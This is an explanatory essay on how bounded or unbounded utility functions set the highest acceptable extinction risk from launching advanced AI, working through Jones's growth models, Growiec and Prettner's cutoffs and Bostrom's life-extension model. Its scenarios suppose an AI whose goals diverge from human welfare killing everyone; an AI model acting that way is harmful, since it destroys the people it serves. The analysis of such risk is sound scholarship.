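# Bounded and Unbounded Utility: How Much AI Risk Can Large Rewards Justify?

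## How a utility function sets a limit on acceptable risk

Advanced AI may make people far richer and healthier, but it may also cause human extinction. Economists and philosophers who study this trade-off often reduce it to a single choice. A society can keep a status quo that is already good, or it can launch a powerful AI system that brings a vast gain with probability 1 − p and kills everyone with probability p. How large can p be before launching becomes a mistake, and could a large enough gain justify any p below 1?

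How much AI risk a large reward can justify depends on the utility function, which gives each possible result a number for use in weighing risks. If the numbers can rise without limit, utility is unbounded, and for any given risk some gain is large enough to outweigh it. If they have a ceiling, utility is bounded, and there are risks that no gain can justify.

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) compares an AI company's decision to release a new model with a taxi driver's offer to jump an opening drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Sane passengers would refuse, because five minutes is trivial next to their lives, and Häggström thinks the gain from releasing the model is similarly small next to the possible loss. People who expect AI to deliver enormous wealth or centuries of extra life would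 put the ratio of gain to loss much higher, and this ratio determines how much risk is acceptable.

### Prospects, expected utility and dominance

An outcome is a description of everything about how things turn out that matters to the choice. A prospect is a list of possible outcomes with their probabilities. In the simplest version of the AI choice, the status quo is a prospect with one outcome and launching is a prospect with two.

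The expected value of a prospect is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The essay *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes two charities, one that saves one person for certain and one that has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The second saves ten people in expectation, so it ranks higher, although it will probably save nobody. Expected utility replaces these values with utilities, and the utility of saving 1,000 people need not be 1,000 times the utility of saving one.

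The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes the classic way to derive utilities from preferences, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave in 1944. If a person's preferences among prospects satisfy four axioms, there is a utility function whose expectation ranks the prospects exactly as the person does. The most important axiom here is continuity. It means that, given a best, a middle and a worst prospect, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the best is a triumphant launch, the middle is the status quo and the worst is extinction, continuity implies that at some probability of extinction, called the risk cutoff, the person is indifferent between launching and not launching.

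Some comparisons need no utility function at all. One prospect stochastically dominates another (in the "first-order" sense, the only one that matters here) if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value, and a higher chance for some level. *Tiny probabilities of great value* has a simple case:

- Prospect C: a 40% chance of saving one life, a 60% chance of saving two.
- Prospect D: a 50% chance of saving one life, a 50% chance of saving two.

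C and D are both certain to save at least one life, and C has the better chance of saving two, so C dominates D. Anyone who prefers to save more lives should pick C, however bold or cautious they are, because every utility function that rises with the number of lives saved gives C the higher expected utility.

Neither launching the AI nor declining to launch it dominates the other, because launching gives a better chance of the vast gain, while declining gives a better chance of a world at least as good as today's. *Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2018) describes dominance as an extremely modest principle that, on its face, permits any attitude to risk. Choosing between launching and declining requires knowing how much the gain counts against the loss.

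### The risk cutoff

Write U_win for the utility of a successful launch, U_now for the utility of the status quo and U_ext for the utility of extinction. Launching has expected utility (1 − p)U_win + pU_ext. Set that equal to U_now, solve for p, and the cutoff is

p* = (U_win − U_now) / (U_win − U_ext)

A rearrangement makes the meaning plainer:

p* / (1 − p*) = (U_win − U_now) / (U_now − U_ext)

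At the cutoff, the odds of extinction equal the gain from success divided by the loss from extinction. A person with a 2% cutoff therefore considers the gain from success to be 1/49 as large as the loss from extinction.

Aaronson, in *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), recalls putting his "Faust parameter" as high as 0.02. This is the chance of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Some readers mistook this cutoff, which reflects his preferences, for his estimate of how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Häggström warns that if every new model may carry a 2% risk, extinction becomes more likely than survival after a few dozen releases (35, if the risks are independent). So the p to compare with the cutoff is the risk of the whole course of action that earns the reward.

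Utility resembles temperature in that its zero point and its unit are arbitrary. Adding a constant to every utility leaves the differences in the formula unchanged, and multiplying every utility by a positive number leaves their ratio unchanged. So one may set extinction at zero without affecting any decision, and the formula shrinks to the one that Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, uses:

p* = 1 − U_now / U_win

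If utility has a ceiling B, U_win cannot exceed B, so the cutoff cannot exceed 1 − U_now/B. This limit is below 100% as long as the present is better than extinction. Without a ceiling, U_now/U_win shrinks towards zero as the reward grows, and the cutoff approaches 100%. The unbounded case is an instance of fanaticism, the thesis that for any sure good and any positive probability, however small, some finite gain at that probability is better than the sure good. Unbounded utility also allows gambles with infinite expected utility, such as the St Petersburg game.

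Setting the utility of extinction at zero doesn't affect the result, but the size of U_now is a substantive claim about how much better present life is than no life, in the same units as the gain. Jones estimates it from what Americans will pay to reduce their risk of death. Those figures imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, or roughly six times the annual consumption per person of about $40,000. If today's consumption is the unit and each utility function is scaled to have a slope of one at that point, U_now is 6.

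We assume that a successful launch multiplies everyone's consumption by k. The table compares three constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility functions, a family economists often use. The parameter γ measures how sharply the function curves. These functions have a ceiling if γ is greater than 1, and none if γ is 1 (the logarithmic case) or less.

| Consumption multiplied by k | γ = 1, no ceiling: 6 + ln k | γ = 1.01, ceiling 106: 106 − 100k^(−0.01) | γ = 2, ceiling 7: 7 − 1/k |
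|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| 10 | 27.7% | 27.5% | 13.0% |
| 55 | 40.0% | 39.6% | 14.1% |
| 1 million | 69.7% | 68.3% | 14.3% |
| 10^258 | 99.0% | 94.3% | 14.3% |
| Limit as k grows | 100% | 94.3% | 14.3% |

All three functions start at 6 with the same slope, so they give similar values to small improvements. For a 55-fold rise in consumption, roughly the gap Jones cites between American living standards and those of the least developed countries, the highest acceptable extinction risk is 40% with the logarithmic function and about 14% with γ = 2. Under the γ = 2 function, doubling consumption provides half of the utility that more consumption could ever add. Even infinite consumption would add only one unit to the present six, so the cutoff for that function never exceeds one in seven, or 14.3%.

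The function in the middle column is the worrying one because, although it is bounded, a person who uses it would still accept a 68% chance of extinction for a million-fold rise in consumption. Its upper bound is so high that it behaves almost exactly like the logarithm over any reward worth discussing. The logarithm itself reaches a 99% cutoff only when the reward is about 10^258 times present consumption; for comparison, the observable universe has around 10^80 atoms.

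An unbounded utility function can also be cautious. Adding a tiny logarithmic term to the cautious function gives 7 − 1/k + 0.001 ln k, which has no ceiling, yet its cutoff is only 14.5% for a million-fold gain and about 21% for a 10^258-fold gain. Knowing whether utility is bounded is therefore of little help to a decision-maker. For any reward that AI could actually deliver, the acceptable risk depends on how the function curves between the status quo and that reward. Boundedness becomes decisive only for someone who takes literally unlimited rewards seriously.

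The formula also treats the status quo as safe. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) disputes this, rejecting the common comparison with Russian roulette in favor of one with a patient considering risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. The formula can account for this objection if U_now is the expected utility of declining, dangers included. The ceiling on utility still limits the acceptable risk, but the limit is higher when declining is more dangerous. Suppose there is a 10% chance of extinction from other causes, which a successful launch would remove. The expected utility of declining then drops from 6 to 5.4, and with a ceiling of 7, the highest possible cutoff rises from 14.3% to 22.9%.

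### Value and utility

How good an outcome is differs from how much it should count in a gamble. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) distinguishes expected value theory, which averages the values of outcomes directly, from expected utility theory, which averages their utilities. Utility must rise with value but need not rise in proportion to it, so utility can have a ceiling even if the value of good outcomes is unlimited. A ceiling requires the utility function to flatten fast enough, which ordinary risk aversion does not guarantee. Logarithmic utility, for example, gives each extra unit of value less weight than the last but still grows without limit.

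Alaoui and Penta (2025), in *What's in a u?*, show how such a ceiling can arise from attitude to risk alone. They split the utility of money into two layers. The inner layer is what money is worth to a person when no risk is involved, and the outer layer is the person's attitude to pure risk. They assume that this attitude doesn't depend on how much the person has of a second good, which they use to measure the value of money. They prove that the outer layer must then be linear or exponential. For someone who dislikes risk, it is (1 − e^(−κx))/κ, where x is value and κ is a positive number that is larger for people who dislike risk more. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) utility. It never exceeds 1/κ, however large x becomes.

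The same function can be applied to whole futures instead of money. If extinction has a value of 0 and the present has a value of 1, the cutoff for acceptable extinction risk can be no higher than e^(−κ), which is about 37% if κ is 1 and about 90% if κ is 0.1. A person with κ = 1 would therefore refuse a 40% risk of extinction even to reach a future they believed was a million times as good as the present.

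The reverse combination, bounded value with unbounded utility, is possible in principle. Suppose a reward of size k has value k/(k + 1), which approaches 1 but never reaches it, and utility k. This requires an extraordinary love of risk, since the last small gains in value must count for more than all the earlier gains combined, and Alaoui and Penta's exponential form excludes it.

Not everyone accepts that a person's attitude to risk is separate from the strength of their preferences among sure outcomes. In the tradition of the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, utility is the satisfaction a person gets from each extra unit of a good. The economists Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage took utility to represent only choices under risk. Stefánsson and Bradley, in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, report the complaint that the orthodox theory conflates two kinds of attitude. An older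 paper, *Relative Risk Aversion*, tries to separate them by comparing a person's utility function with the strength of their preferences among sure outcomes.

If utility only records which gambles a person would take, then "my utility is bounded" restates "there are risks I would refuse whatever the reward" and cannot also be the reason for refusing. The reason has to be either a limit on value or an aversion to risk. Appealing to a limit on value means defending the claim that, past some point, even colossal improvements make the world hardly any better. Risk aversion allows value to be unlimited, but it has to be very strong, and Beckstead and Thomas think it too extreme to be plausible.

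### Bounded in which good, and in which direction

Whether utility has a ceiling also depends on which good is counted. Jones's social planner multiplies the utility of each person's consumption by the number of people, so with γ = 2 total utility is bounded in consumption but grows in proportion to population. Suppose a successful launch brings unlimited consumption and ten times as many people. Total utility per present inhabitant rises from 6 to 70, and the cutoff is 91%, compared with 14.3% if the population stays the same. The planner values each person's consumption the same way in both cases.

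Life-years can have the same effect. Bostrom compares a remaining life expectancy of 40 years without superintelligence to one of about 1,400 years with it. If every year counts equally, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%.

A ceiling is more plausible for some of these goods than for others. Beckstead and Thomas allow that extra happy years for one person might have bounded value, though they doubt it, and they find a bound less plausible for other goods. Under total utilitarianism, the view that the best world has the greatest sum of wellbeing, the thousandth additional good life counts as much as the first, so the value of creating lives has no limit. A person can consistently treat the value of consumption as bounded and the value of additional lives as unbounded. The acceptable risk then depends heavily on which of the two AI is expected to supply.

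A ceiling on the utility of good outcomes does not imply a floor on the utility of bad ones. Extinction has a fixed utility, but a launch could also fail in ways worse than extinction, for instance by leaving vast numbers of people in lasting misery. The utility of such a failure is below zero and replaces U_ext in the formula. With utilities of 7 for success and 6 for the present, a failure at 0 gives a cutoff of 14.3%, as before, and a failure at −93 gives 1%. If utility has a ceiling but no floor, a bad enough failure can bring the cutoff arbitrarily close to zero, however large the prize. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of a floor, because additional years of bad life do not seem to become less bad as they add up.

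## How much extinction risk faster growth can justify

The cutoff formula does not determine how large AI's reward would be or how quickly the danger would build up. Jones uses models of economic growth to supply both in *The AI Dilemma*, released as a working paper in 2023 and published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024. In one model, society chooses how many years to run a dangerous AI, and in the other it makes a single, permanent choice about whether to adopt AI at all. Jones wanted to find out which assumptions most affect the answer, and does not present either model as a verdict on whether to shut AI down.

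### How long to run the AI

Suppose that AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and that each year of running it brings a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). Jones simplifies by letting all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. Society picks T and rolls the dice, and if it survives, everyone consumes the same amount for ever after. Expected welfare is then proportional to

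e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT))

where u is the utility of a year's consumption and extinction has a utility of zero. Population size and the discount rate only multiply this by a constant, so they have no effect on the best T.

One more year of AI brings a probability δ of losing u(c). It also adds gc to consumption, which is worth gc × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one extra unit. A planner who wants the highest expected welfare keeps going while the gain exceeds the loss and stops at the consumption level c* where the two are equal:

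v(c*) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c)c)

The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life in years of consumption. Dividing u(c) by u′(c) turns utility into money, and dividing again by c turns the money into a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones's present-day figure of 6 rests on a value of about $10 million for the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left. American policymakers still value lives at about that much, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

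As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from extra money. How fast it rises depends on γ. Jones sets g at 10%, five times the usual American growth rate, and δ at 1%, a number Jones admits is made up. The ratio g/δ is then 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1) and today's consumption as the unit, v(c) = 6 + ln c. The logarithm has to rise by 4, so c* = e⁴, or about 55. Consumption growing at 10% a year takes 40 years to rise 55-fold. Over those 40 years, an extinction risk of 1% a year adds up to 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

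With γ = 2, v(c) = 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when c = 11/7. Consumption should therefore rise by only 57%, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk of extinction. With γ = 3, the AI runs for 2.4 years, and the risk is 2%.

The planner turns the AI on only if g/δ exceeds the initial value of a year of life, which is 6 for every utility function in the comparison. With 10% growth, the annual risk must therefore be below 10%/6, or about 1.7%. If δ is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5 and the planner never turns the AI on, whatever γ is. The curvature of utility affects only how long to run the AI once it is on.

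These risks are lower than the cutoffs in the previous section because the planner stops as soon as another year isn't worth its risk. The logarithmic planner would accept a risk of up to 40% for a 55-fold gain offered as a single package.

A ceiling on utility makes a large difference to the total risk a planner takes when AI becomes safer. In this model, the total risk depends only on the ratio g/δ. If the annual risk falls from 1% to 0.5%, the logarithmic planner runs the AI for 140 years instead of 40, and the total risk rises from 33% to 50%. As the annual risk approaches zero, this planner's total risk approaches 63%. With γ = 2, which puts a ceiling on utility, the total risk never exceeds about 5.4% at any growth rate or annual risk.

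The assumption that consumption stops growing forever once the AI is switched off inflates the longer runs. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*, adds 2% growth after the switch-off and spreads the risk over time. For a nearly logarithmic function (γ = 1.01), with 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the best run falls from 37 years to 15, and the total extinction risk falls from 31% to 14%.

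### A single decision to adopt

Jones's other model also includes growth without AI. If society declines AI, consumption grows by 2% a year. If it adopts AI, it faces the extinction risk immediately, and survivors enjoy faster growth forever. Welfare is the discounted sum of the utility of everyone alive in each future year, with an effective discount rate r of 2%. One percentage point of r is impatience minus the birth rate, and the other is the ordinary death rate, which AI doesn't change in this model. The cutoff is still 1 − U_now/U_win, but each U is now the value of an entire future.

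| γ | Cutoff if AI brings 10% growth | Cutoff if AI brings infinite consumption | The same, if nothing grows without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 94.3% |
| 1.5 | 10.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 14.3% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 7.7% |

Jones reports the figures for 10% growth and infinite consumption for γ = 1.01, 2 and 3. The row for γ = 1.5 and the last column are calculated with the same formulas.

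For infinite consumption, the cutoff has a simple form:

p* = 1/(1 + (γ − 1)v) × 1/(1 + (γ − 1)g₀/r)

Here g₀ is growth without AI. With γ = 2, v = 6 and both g₀ and r at 2%, this is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, or 7.1%. The factor of 1/7 is the 14.3% from the previous section, which assumed the status quo never improved, and the factor of 1/2 is the effect of ordinary growth.

With γ = 2, a year's utility can't exceed 7, so a future of infinite consumption has a discounted total utility of 7/0.02 = 350. Staying at today's utility of 6 gives a total of 300. With 2% growth, utility in year t is 7 − e^(−0.02t), and the discounted total is 350 − 1/0.04 = 325. Ordinary growth therefore provides half of the improvement that infinite consumption could bring, without the risk. The gamble adds only the other 25, so it can justify an extinction risk of at most 25/350, or 7.1%.

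The same arithmetic explains why a singularity (Jones's term for explosive growth that makes consumption infinite) is worth so little more than 10% growth. A future with 10% growth is worth 350 − 1/0.12, or about 342, which is two-thirds of the way from 325 to the ceiling of 350. With γ = 1.01, the ceiling is so high that 10% growth falls far short of it, and the cutoffs for 10% growth and a singularity are 58 percentage points apart.

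If γ is 1 or less, the cutoff for infinite consumption is 100%. Jones finds this unappealing and points out that much of economics assumes γ > 1. But we can't measure γ by whether we like its implications, and actual measurements support the cautious values less than Jones's remark suggests.

### Evidence on γ

In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model* (2024), the blogger harsimony puts people's measured γ at around 1.5. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2026), the economists Growiec and Prettner also prefer 1.5, and they try values from 0.7 to 2, a range they think comfortably covers the reasonable estimates. On Jones's assumptions, γ = 1.5 gives a cutoff of about 10% extinction risk for 10% growth, twice the cutoff for γ = 2.

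However, γ determines three things in these models: how much people dislike gambles over consumption, how reluctant they are to let consumption vary from year to year, and how fast the value of life rises with income. The same value may not fit all three. Growiec and Prettner warn that people's wish to smooth consumption over time may be a poor guide to humanity's willingness to risk extinction.

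Since the AI gamble trades consumption against survival, the most relevant evidence is how people trade money against their own safety. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (2025), Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, derives γ from this evidence. The value of a year of life in dollars is u/u′. When consumption rises by 1%, u rises by 1/v percent and u′ falls by γ percent, so the value of life rises by γ + 1/v percent, or γ + 0.17 percent when v = 6. Lashkari cites studies in which the value of life rises by 0.5% to 1% for each 1% rise in income, which implies a γ between 0.3 and 0.8.

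Every value in this range is below 1, so utility has no ceiling. With γ = 2, a person with twice the income would pay more than four times as much to avoid the same risk of death, but in the studies Lashkari cites, such a person pays at most about twice as much.

Taken at face value, these estimates imply that Jones's planner would take extreme risks even without a singularity. If γ is 0.8 and consumption grows by 10% a year, utility eventually grows by 2% a year, exactly offsetting the discount rate. The discounted total is then infinite, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for permanent 10% growth. The highest acceptable risk falls to 56% if γ is 0.9 and 36% if γ is 1. Because this cutoff changes so quickly with γ, estimates that range from 0.3 to 0.8 are far too imprecise to settle which cutoff applies to humanity, but they do undermine the claim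 that realistic preferences make the planner cautious.

### Incomes that nobody has had

Even a perfect measurement of γ among people alive today would not reveal whether utility has a ceiling, because a ceiling depends on what happens at consumption levels that nobody has reached. Consider a utility function that is logarithmic up to 100 times today's consumption and then continues as

6 + ln 100 + 1 − 100/k

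where k is consumption as a multiple of today's. The two pieces meet at k = 100 with the same slope. In any choice that involves less than 100 times today's consumption, someone with this function behaves exactly like someone with logarithmic utility. Yet the function never exceeds 11.6. If the status quo stays at 6, its cutoff for infinite consumption is 48%, compared with 100% for the logarithm. It is just as easy to attach a logarithmic tail to the γ = 2 function, which removes the ceiling without changing any choice that anyone has yet faced.

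The CRRA family makes this problem easy to miss because it holds γ constant at every level of consumption. Fitting γ to people with ordinary incomes therefore also fixes the value of being a billion times richer. Jones's results rely on this extrapolation to very different degrees. The 4.5-year run with γ = 2 ends with consumption 57% above the American average, a level that many people already enjoy. The singularity cutoffs depend almost entirely on the shape of the utility function at consumption levels for which there is no data.

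Houlden passes on an argument from the economist Philip Trammell that the ceiling may also move, because the best life money can buy depends on which products exist. A person with unlimited wealth today can live better than one with unlimited wealth 1,000 years ago, thanks to new medicines, foods and electronics. An AI that invented new goods might raise the ceiling as well as bring people closer to it. If it raised the ceiling from 7 to 8, the highest cutoff in the static case would go from 14.3% to 25%. We can't rule this out from today's spending habits, which reflect only the goods now on sale.

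### Zero utility for extinction

Setting the utility of death to zero is mathematically harmless, but Jones also assumes that extinction is bad only because each person dies and later people are never born. Jones values every lost year of life by the same standard, which is based on what living people will pay to protect themselves.

The planner is therefore indifferent between 10% of the population dying for certain and a 10% chance that everyone dies. Jones points this out and notes that many people instinctively consider the risk to everyone worse, which could justify lower cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner offer an evolutionary reason for the instinct: births can make up for scattered deaths but not for the death of everyone. Lashkari also questions whether human extinction is the same as the death of all individuals.

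With γ = 2 and infinite consumption as the prize, the gain is 25 and the loss from extinction is 325, so the cutoff is 25/350, or 7.1%. If extinction is twice as bad as this because it also ends every culture and shared project, the loss is 650 and the cutoff drops to 25/675, or 3.7%. When the cutoff is small, doubling the loss roughly halves the cutoff. A person who thinks extinction is ten times as bad as in the model would accept a risk of less than 1%.

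### Why Growiec and Prettner's cutoffs are so low

Growiec and Prettner ask nearly the same question as Jones and get far more extreme answers. In their main comparison, consumption grows by 1.75% a year if humans keep making the key decisions. If AI takes over those decisions, consumption grows by 30% a year if the AI's goals match human welfare, and everyone dies at once if they don't. With a 3% discount rate, the planner accepts any extinction risk short of certainty if γ is 0.7, a 45% risk if γ is 1, 0.28% if γ is 1.5, and about 0.001% if γ is 2.

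Tolerance again falls sharply as γ rises past 1, but this confirms Jones less strongly than it seems to, because most of the extra steepness comes from how Growiec and Prettner set the zero of utility. Jones fits each utility function to the observed value of life. Growiec and Prettner instead give zero utility both to death and to consumption at the minimum needed to survive, and measure all consumption in multiples of that minimum. Their results imply that they put today's consumption at about 47,000 times subsistence. For an American who consumes $40,000 a year, that would make subsistence less than a dollar a year.

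This choice greatly affects the value of life, as the table shows. The last column keeps their growth and discount rates but sets the value of a year of life at 6, as Jones does.

| γ | Years of consumption that a year of life is worth in their model | Their cutoff | Cutoff with a year of life worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 8% |

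At $40,000 of consumption a year, a year of life worth 430 years of consumption is worth about $17 million, and one worth 47,000 years is worth almost $2 billion. Nobody spends anywhere near this much on safety per year of life saved. With a realistic value of life, their preferred γ of 1.5 gives a cutoff of 16%, more than fifty times the cutoff they report.

The correction matters for their conclusion. They argue that a planner with realistic risk aversion would avoid this kind of AI in nearly all scenarios, unless it were almost completely safe. They also report that the heads of leading AI companies have put the probability of doom at about 10–25%. With a cutoff of 0.28%, going ahead at those odds is indefensible. A cutoff of 16% falls in the middle of that range, so whether to go ahead depends on whose estimate is right.

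The same problem affects their results for delayed extinction. Suppose AI brings 30% growth and then, after some number of years, certainly kills everyone. With γ = 1.5, they find that the planner would accept this only if extinction came at least 196 years after the takeover. With a year of life worth 6, the figure falls to about 63 years. They also consider a danger that builds up as consumption grows, which the planner essentially never accepts with γ = 1.5.

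Their case for spending on safety is more robust because it uses logarithmic utility, under which their value of life is fairly close to Jones's. The planner who would tolerate a 45% risk would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk. This is less strange than it sounds, because giving up 87.5% divides consumption by eight, and an economy growing at 30% a year makes up an eightfold loss in about seven years. A planner can accept a large risk if there is no alternative and still be willing to give up a lot of consumption to reduce it.

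### Growth in the number of people

For a total utilitarian, a ceiling on each person's utility does not cap total utility if the population can keep growing. harsimony points out that an AI able to double lifespans and create infinite growth could surely change the birth rate too. harsimony adds that the population might grow even faster if digital minds count as people.

In Jones's adoption model, faster population growth works like a lower discount rate. With γ = 2, a future of infinite consumption is worth 7/(0.02 − x), where x is the amount that AI adds to annual population growth. The future without AI is still worth 325. If AI adds half a percentage point to population growth, the highest acceptable extinction risk rises from 7.1% to 30%. It rises to 54% with one point and 77% with one and a half. At two points, the future of infinite consumption has infinite value and any risk short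 of certain extinction is acceptable, even though no individual's utility exceeds 7.

harsimony gets a similar figure, 52%, for an AI that raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, and objects that the model can recommend "suicidal levels of risk", which would be ruinous if repeated.

Houlden finds the same effect in the model where society chooses how long to run the AI. If the population grows at a rate n while the AI is on, the stopping rule becomes v(c*) = g/(δ − n), so each percentage point of population growth offsets one percentage point of annual extinction risk. In the case with 10% growth and a 2% annual risk, every planner refused to start. Adding 1% annual population growth brings the effective risk back to 1%, and the logarithmic planner now runs the AI for 40 years. The true annual risk is still 2%, so the chance of extinction over those 40 years is 55%. If n is at least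 as large as δ, there is never a reason to stop.

One way to avoid this is to give extra people diminishing value as well, which harsimony tries in two ways. The first makes value proportional to the logarithm of population and gives a cutoff of 36%. This figure is unreliable because the calculation sets the present population to 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so today's people have no value. The second applies a CRRA function to population and gives a cutoff of 8%. The cutoff stays at 8% however fast the population grows after AI, provided the calculation starts from today's actual population. Both versions make a happy life count for less when many other people already exist, which a total utilitarian will not accept.

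Growiec and Prettner avoid the issue by assuming that AI leaves population growth unchanged, so their low cutoffs depend on this assumption as well as on the value of life they use. But even if AI never raised the birth rate, longer lives would make the population larger.

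## Longer lives as the reward

Longer lives, like a larger population, get around the ceiling on utility from consumption by adding more years of utility instead of making each year better. With γ = 2, a year is worth 6 today and never more than 7, so someone with 40 years left has 240 units of utility ahead. Infinite consumption would raise this to 280, which justifies a risk of at most 14.3%, the same limit as before. Another 40 years at today's consumption would raise it to 480, which justifies a risk of up to 50%. If AI could keep adding years without limit, the acceptable risk would approach 100%.

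### Halving the death rate

Jones adds longer lives to the model in which society makes a single decision about AI. Without AI, 1% of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. A successful AI halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth, deaths unchanged | 10% growth, deaths halved | Infinite consumption, deaths halved | Ordinary 2% growth, deaths halved |
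|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 95.1% | 28.3% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 30.4% | 25.8% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 26.9% | 25.4% |

Jones reports every column except the last, which applies the same formulas to an AI that does not raise growth. With γ = 2, the future without AI is worth 325, as before. Halving the death rate lowers the effective discount rate from 2% to 1.5%, so a future with 10% growth is worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458. The cutoff is 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

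The last column barely changes with γ. Jones explains that deaths averted and deaths risked are "in the same units". If AI brings an annual extinction risk of δ and people die of other causes at a rate m, a person's chance of surviving T years is e^(−(δ + m)T), so only the sum of the two risks matters. An AI that adds half a percentage point of extinction risk and removes half a point of ordinary mortality leaves everyone's chances of survival unchanged. Extra consumption must be converted into utility before it can be compared with death, and a steeply curved utility function gives it little value. Longer life does not lose value in this way, and the cutoff in this model never falls below 25%, however high γ is. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), Jones calls the size of the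 jump a surprise.

Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy in Jones's model only because he assumes the same risk of dying at every age. Real death rates among adults double with roughly every eight years of age, so halving them would give each person the death rate of someone eight years younger. This adds at most about eight years of life. For a person with 40 years left, eight more years would justify a risk of at most 1 − 40/48, or 17%, even without discounting. Jones's higher figures require medicine that slows aging.

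Part of the reward in this model goes to people who are not yet born. The birth rate stays fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster forever. Taking half a percentage point off the death rate has the same effect on total welfare as adding half a point to population growth, so both give a cutoff of 30% for infinite consumption. Jones shows that permanent population growth isn't essential, using an example in which the same number of people are born every year and each lives twice as long. A planner who doesn't discount the future would accept a 50% risk of extinction in exchange for these longer lives.

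If AI also lengthens lives, caring more about the distant future raises the cutoff instead of lowering it. Suppose the planner's effective discount rate without AI is 0.55% instead of 2%. With γ = 2, the cutoff for infinite consumption alone falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction destroys a more valuable future. If AI also halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation benefits from longer lives. This reversal assumes that humanity will never get longer lives without taking the gamble. If later generations could develop the same medicine more safely, extinction would deprive them of long lives too, and caring about them would again lower the cutoff.

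### Bostrom's go/no-go model

Bostrom considers only how long people alive today can expect to live. Worldwide, life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes the average person has 40 years left without superintelligence. A successful launch would permanently give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

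If launching now kills everyone with probability p, it raises life expectancy whenever (1 − p) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which gives the 97% cutoff mentioned earlier. Bostrom also allows for a better quality of life after a successful launch, which multiplies the value of each year:

| Life expectancy after success | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
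| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

In the top row, AI improves medicine but people still age. A gain of 20 years still justifies a one-in-three risk of killing everyone. The tolerance for risk is high even without near-immortality because every expected year counts equally.

Bostrom's model for this result includes only the interests of people who already exist, which is called a person-affecting perspective. He leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work, and says that the paper does not by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion that followed, he added that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered, though it might be part of a more plausible view.

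The cutoff depends heavily on counting only existing people. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 100,000 years at its present size, and that later generations would get life-extending medicine whether or not anyone launches now. Extinction would eliminate 100,000 life-years per person alive today, while a successful launch would add only 1,360. If all these years count equally, the cutoff is 1,360/101,360, or 1.3%.

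### Diminishing value of extra years

The 97% figure treats a 1,400-year life as exactly 35 times as good as a 40-year one. Bostrom doubts that most people feel this way, since few would accept a coin flip that either doubles their remaining years or kills them at once. Bostrom's later models, which also let society wait while AI becomes safer, therefore use a power function:

u(x) = x^(1−γ)/(1 − γ)

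This is the CRRA function again, but x is now an amount of life instead of consumption. Bostrom takes values of γ from health economics, ranging from 0.15 to 0.35 with 0.26 in the middle, all below 1, so utility has no ceiling. If the two lives last exactly 40 and 1,400 years and nobody discounts the future, the cutoff with γ = 0.26 is 1 − (40/1,400)^0.74, or 93%. With γ = 0.35 it is still 90%.

Raising γ above 1 would cap this function but also make utility fall to minus infinity as remaining life approaches zero. Nobody with such a function would accept any risk of immediate death, even the risk of crossing a road. Jones avoids this by setting the utility of death separately. A bounded utility function for years of life needs a different form. As a robustness check, Bostrom uses the exponential (CARA) function introduced earlier. With this function, the cutoff for a person with 40 years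 left never exceeds e^(−40κ), however long a life they are offered.

| Utility function | Cutoff for 80 years | Cutoff for 1,400 years | Limit for an endless life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, γ = 0.26 | 40% | 93% | 100% |
| Exponential, κ = 0.004 | 46% | 85% | 85% |
| Exponential, κ = 0.03 | 23% | 30% | 30% |
| Exponential, κ = 0.05 | 12% | 13.5% | 13.5% |

Bostrom's own value of κ is 0.004. He chose it for quality-adjusted years discounted at 3% a year, but the table uses ordinary calendar years, so its cutoffs are only illustrative.

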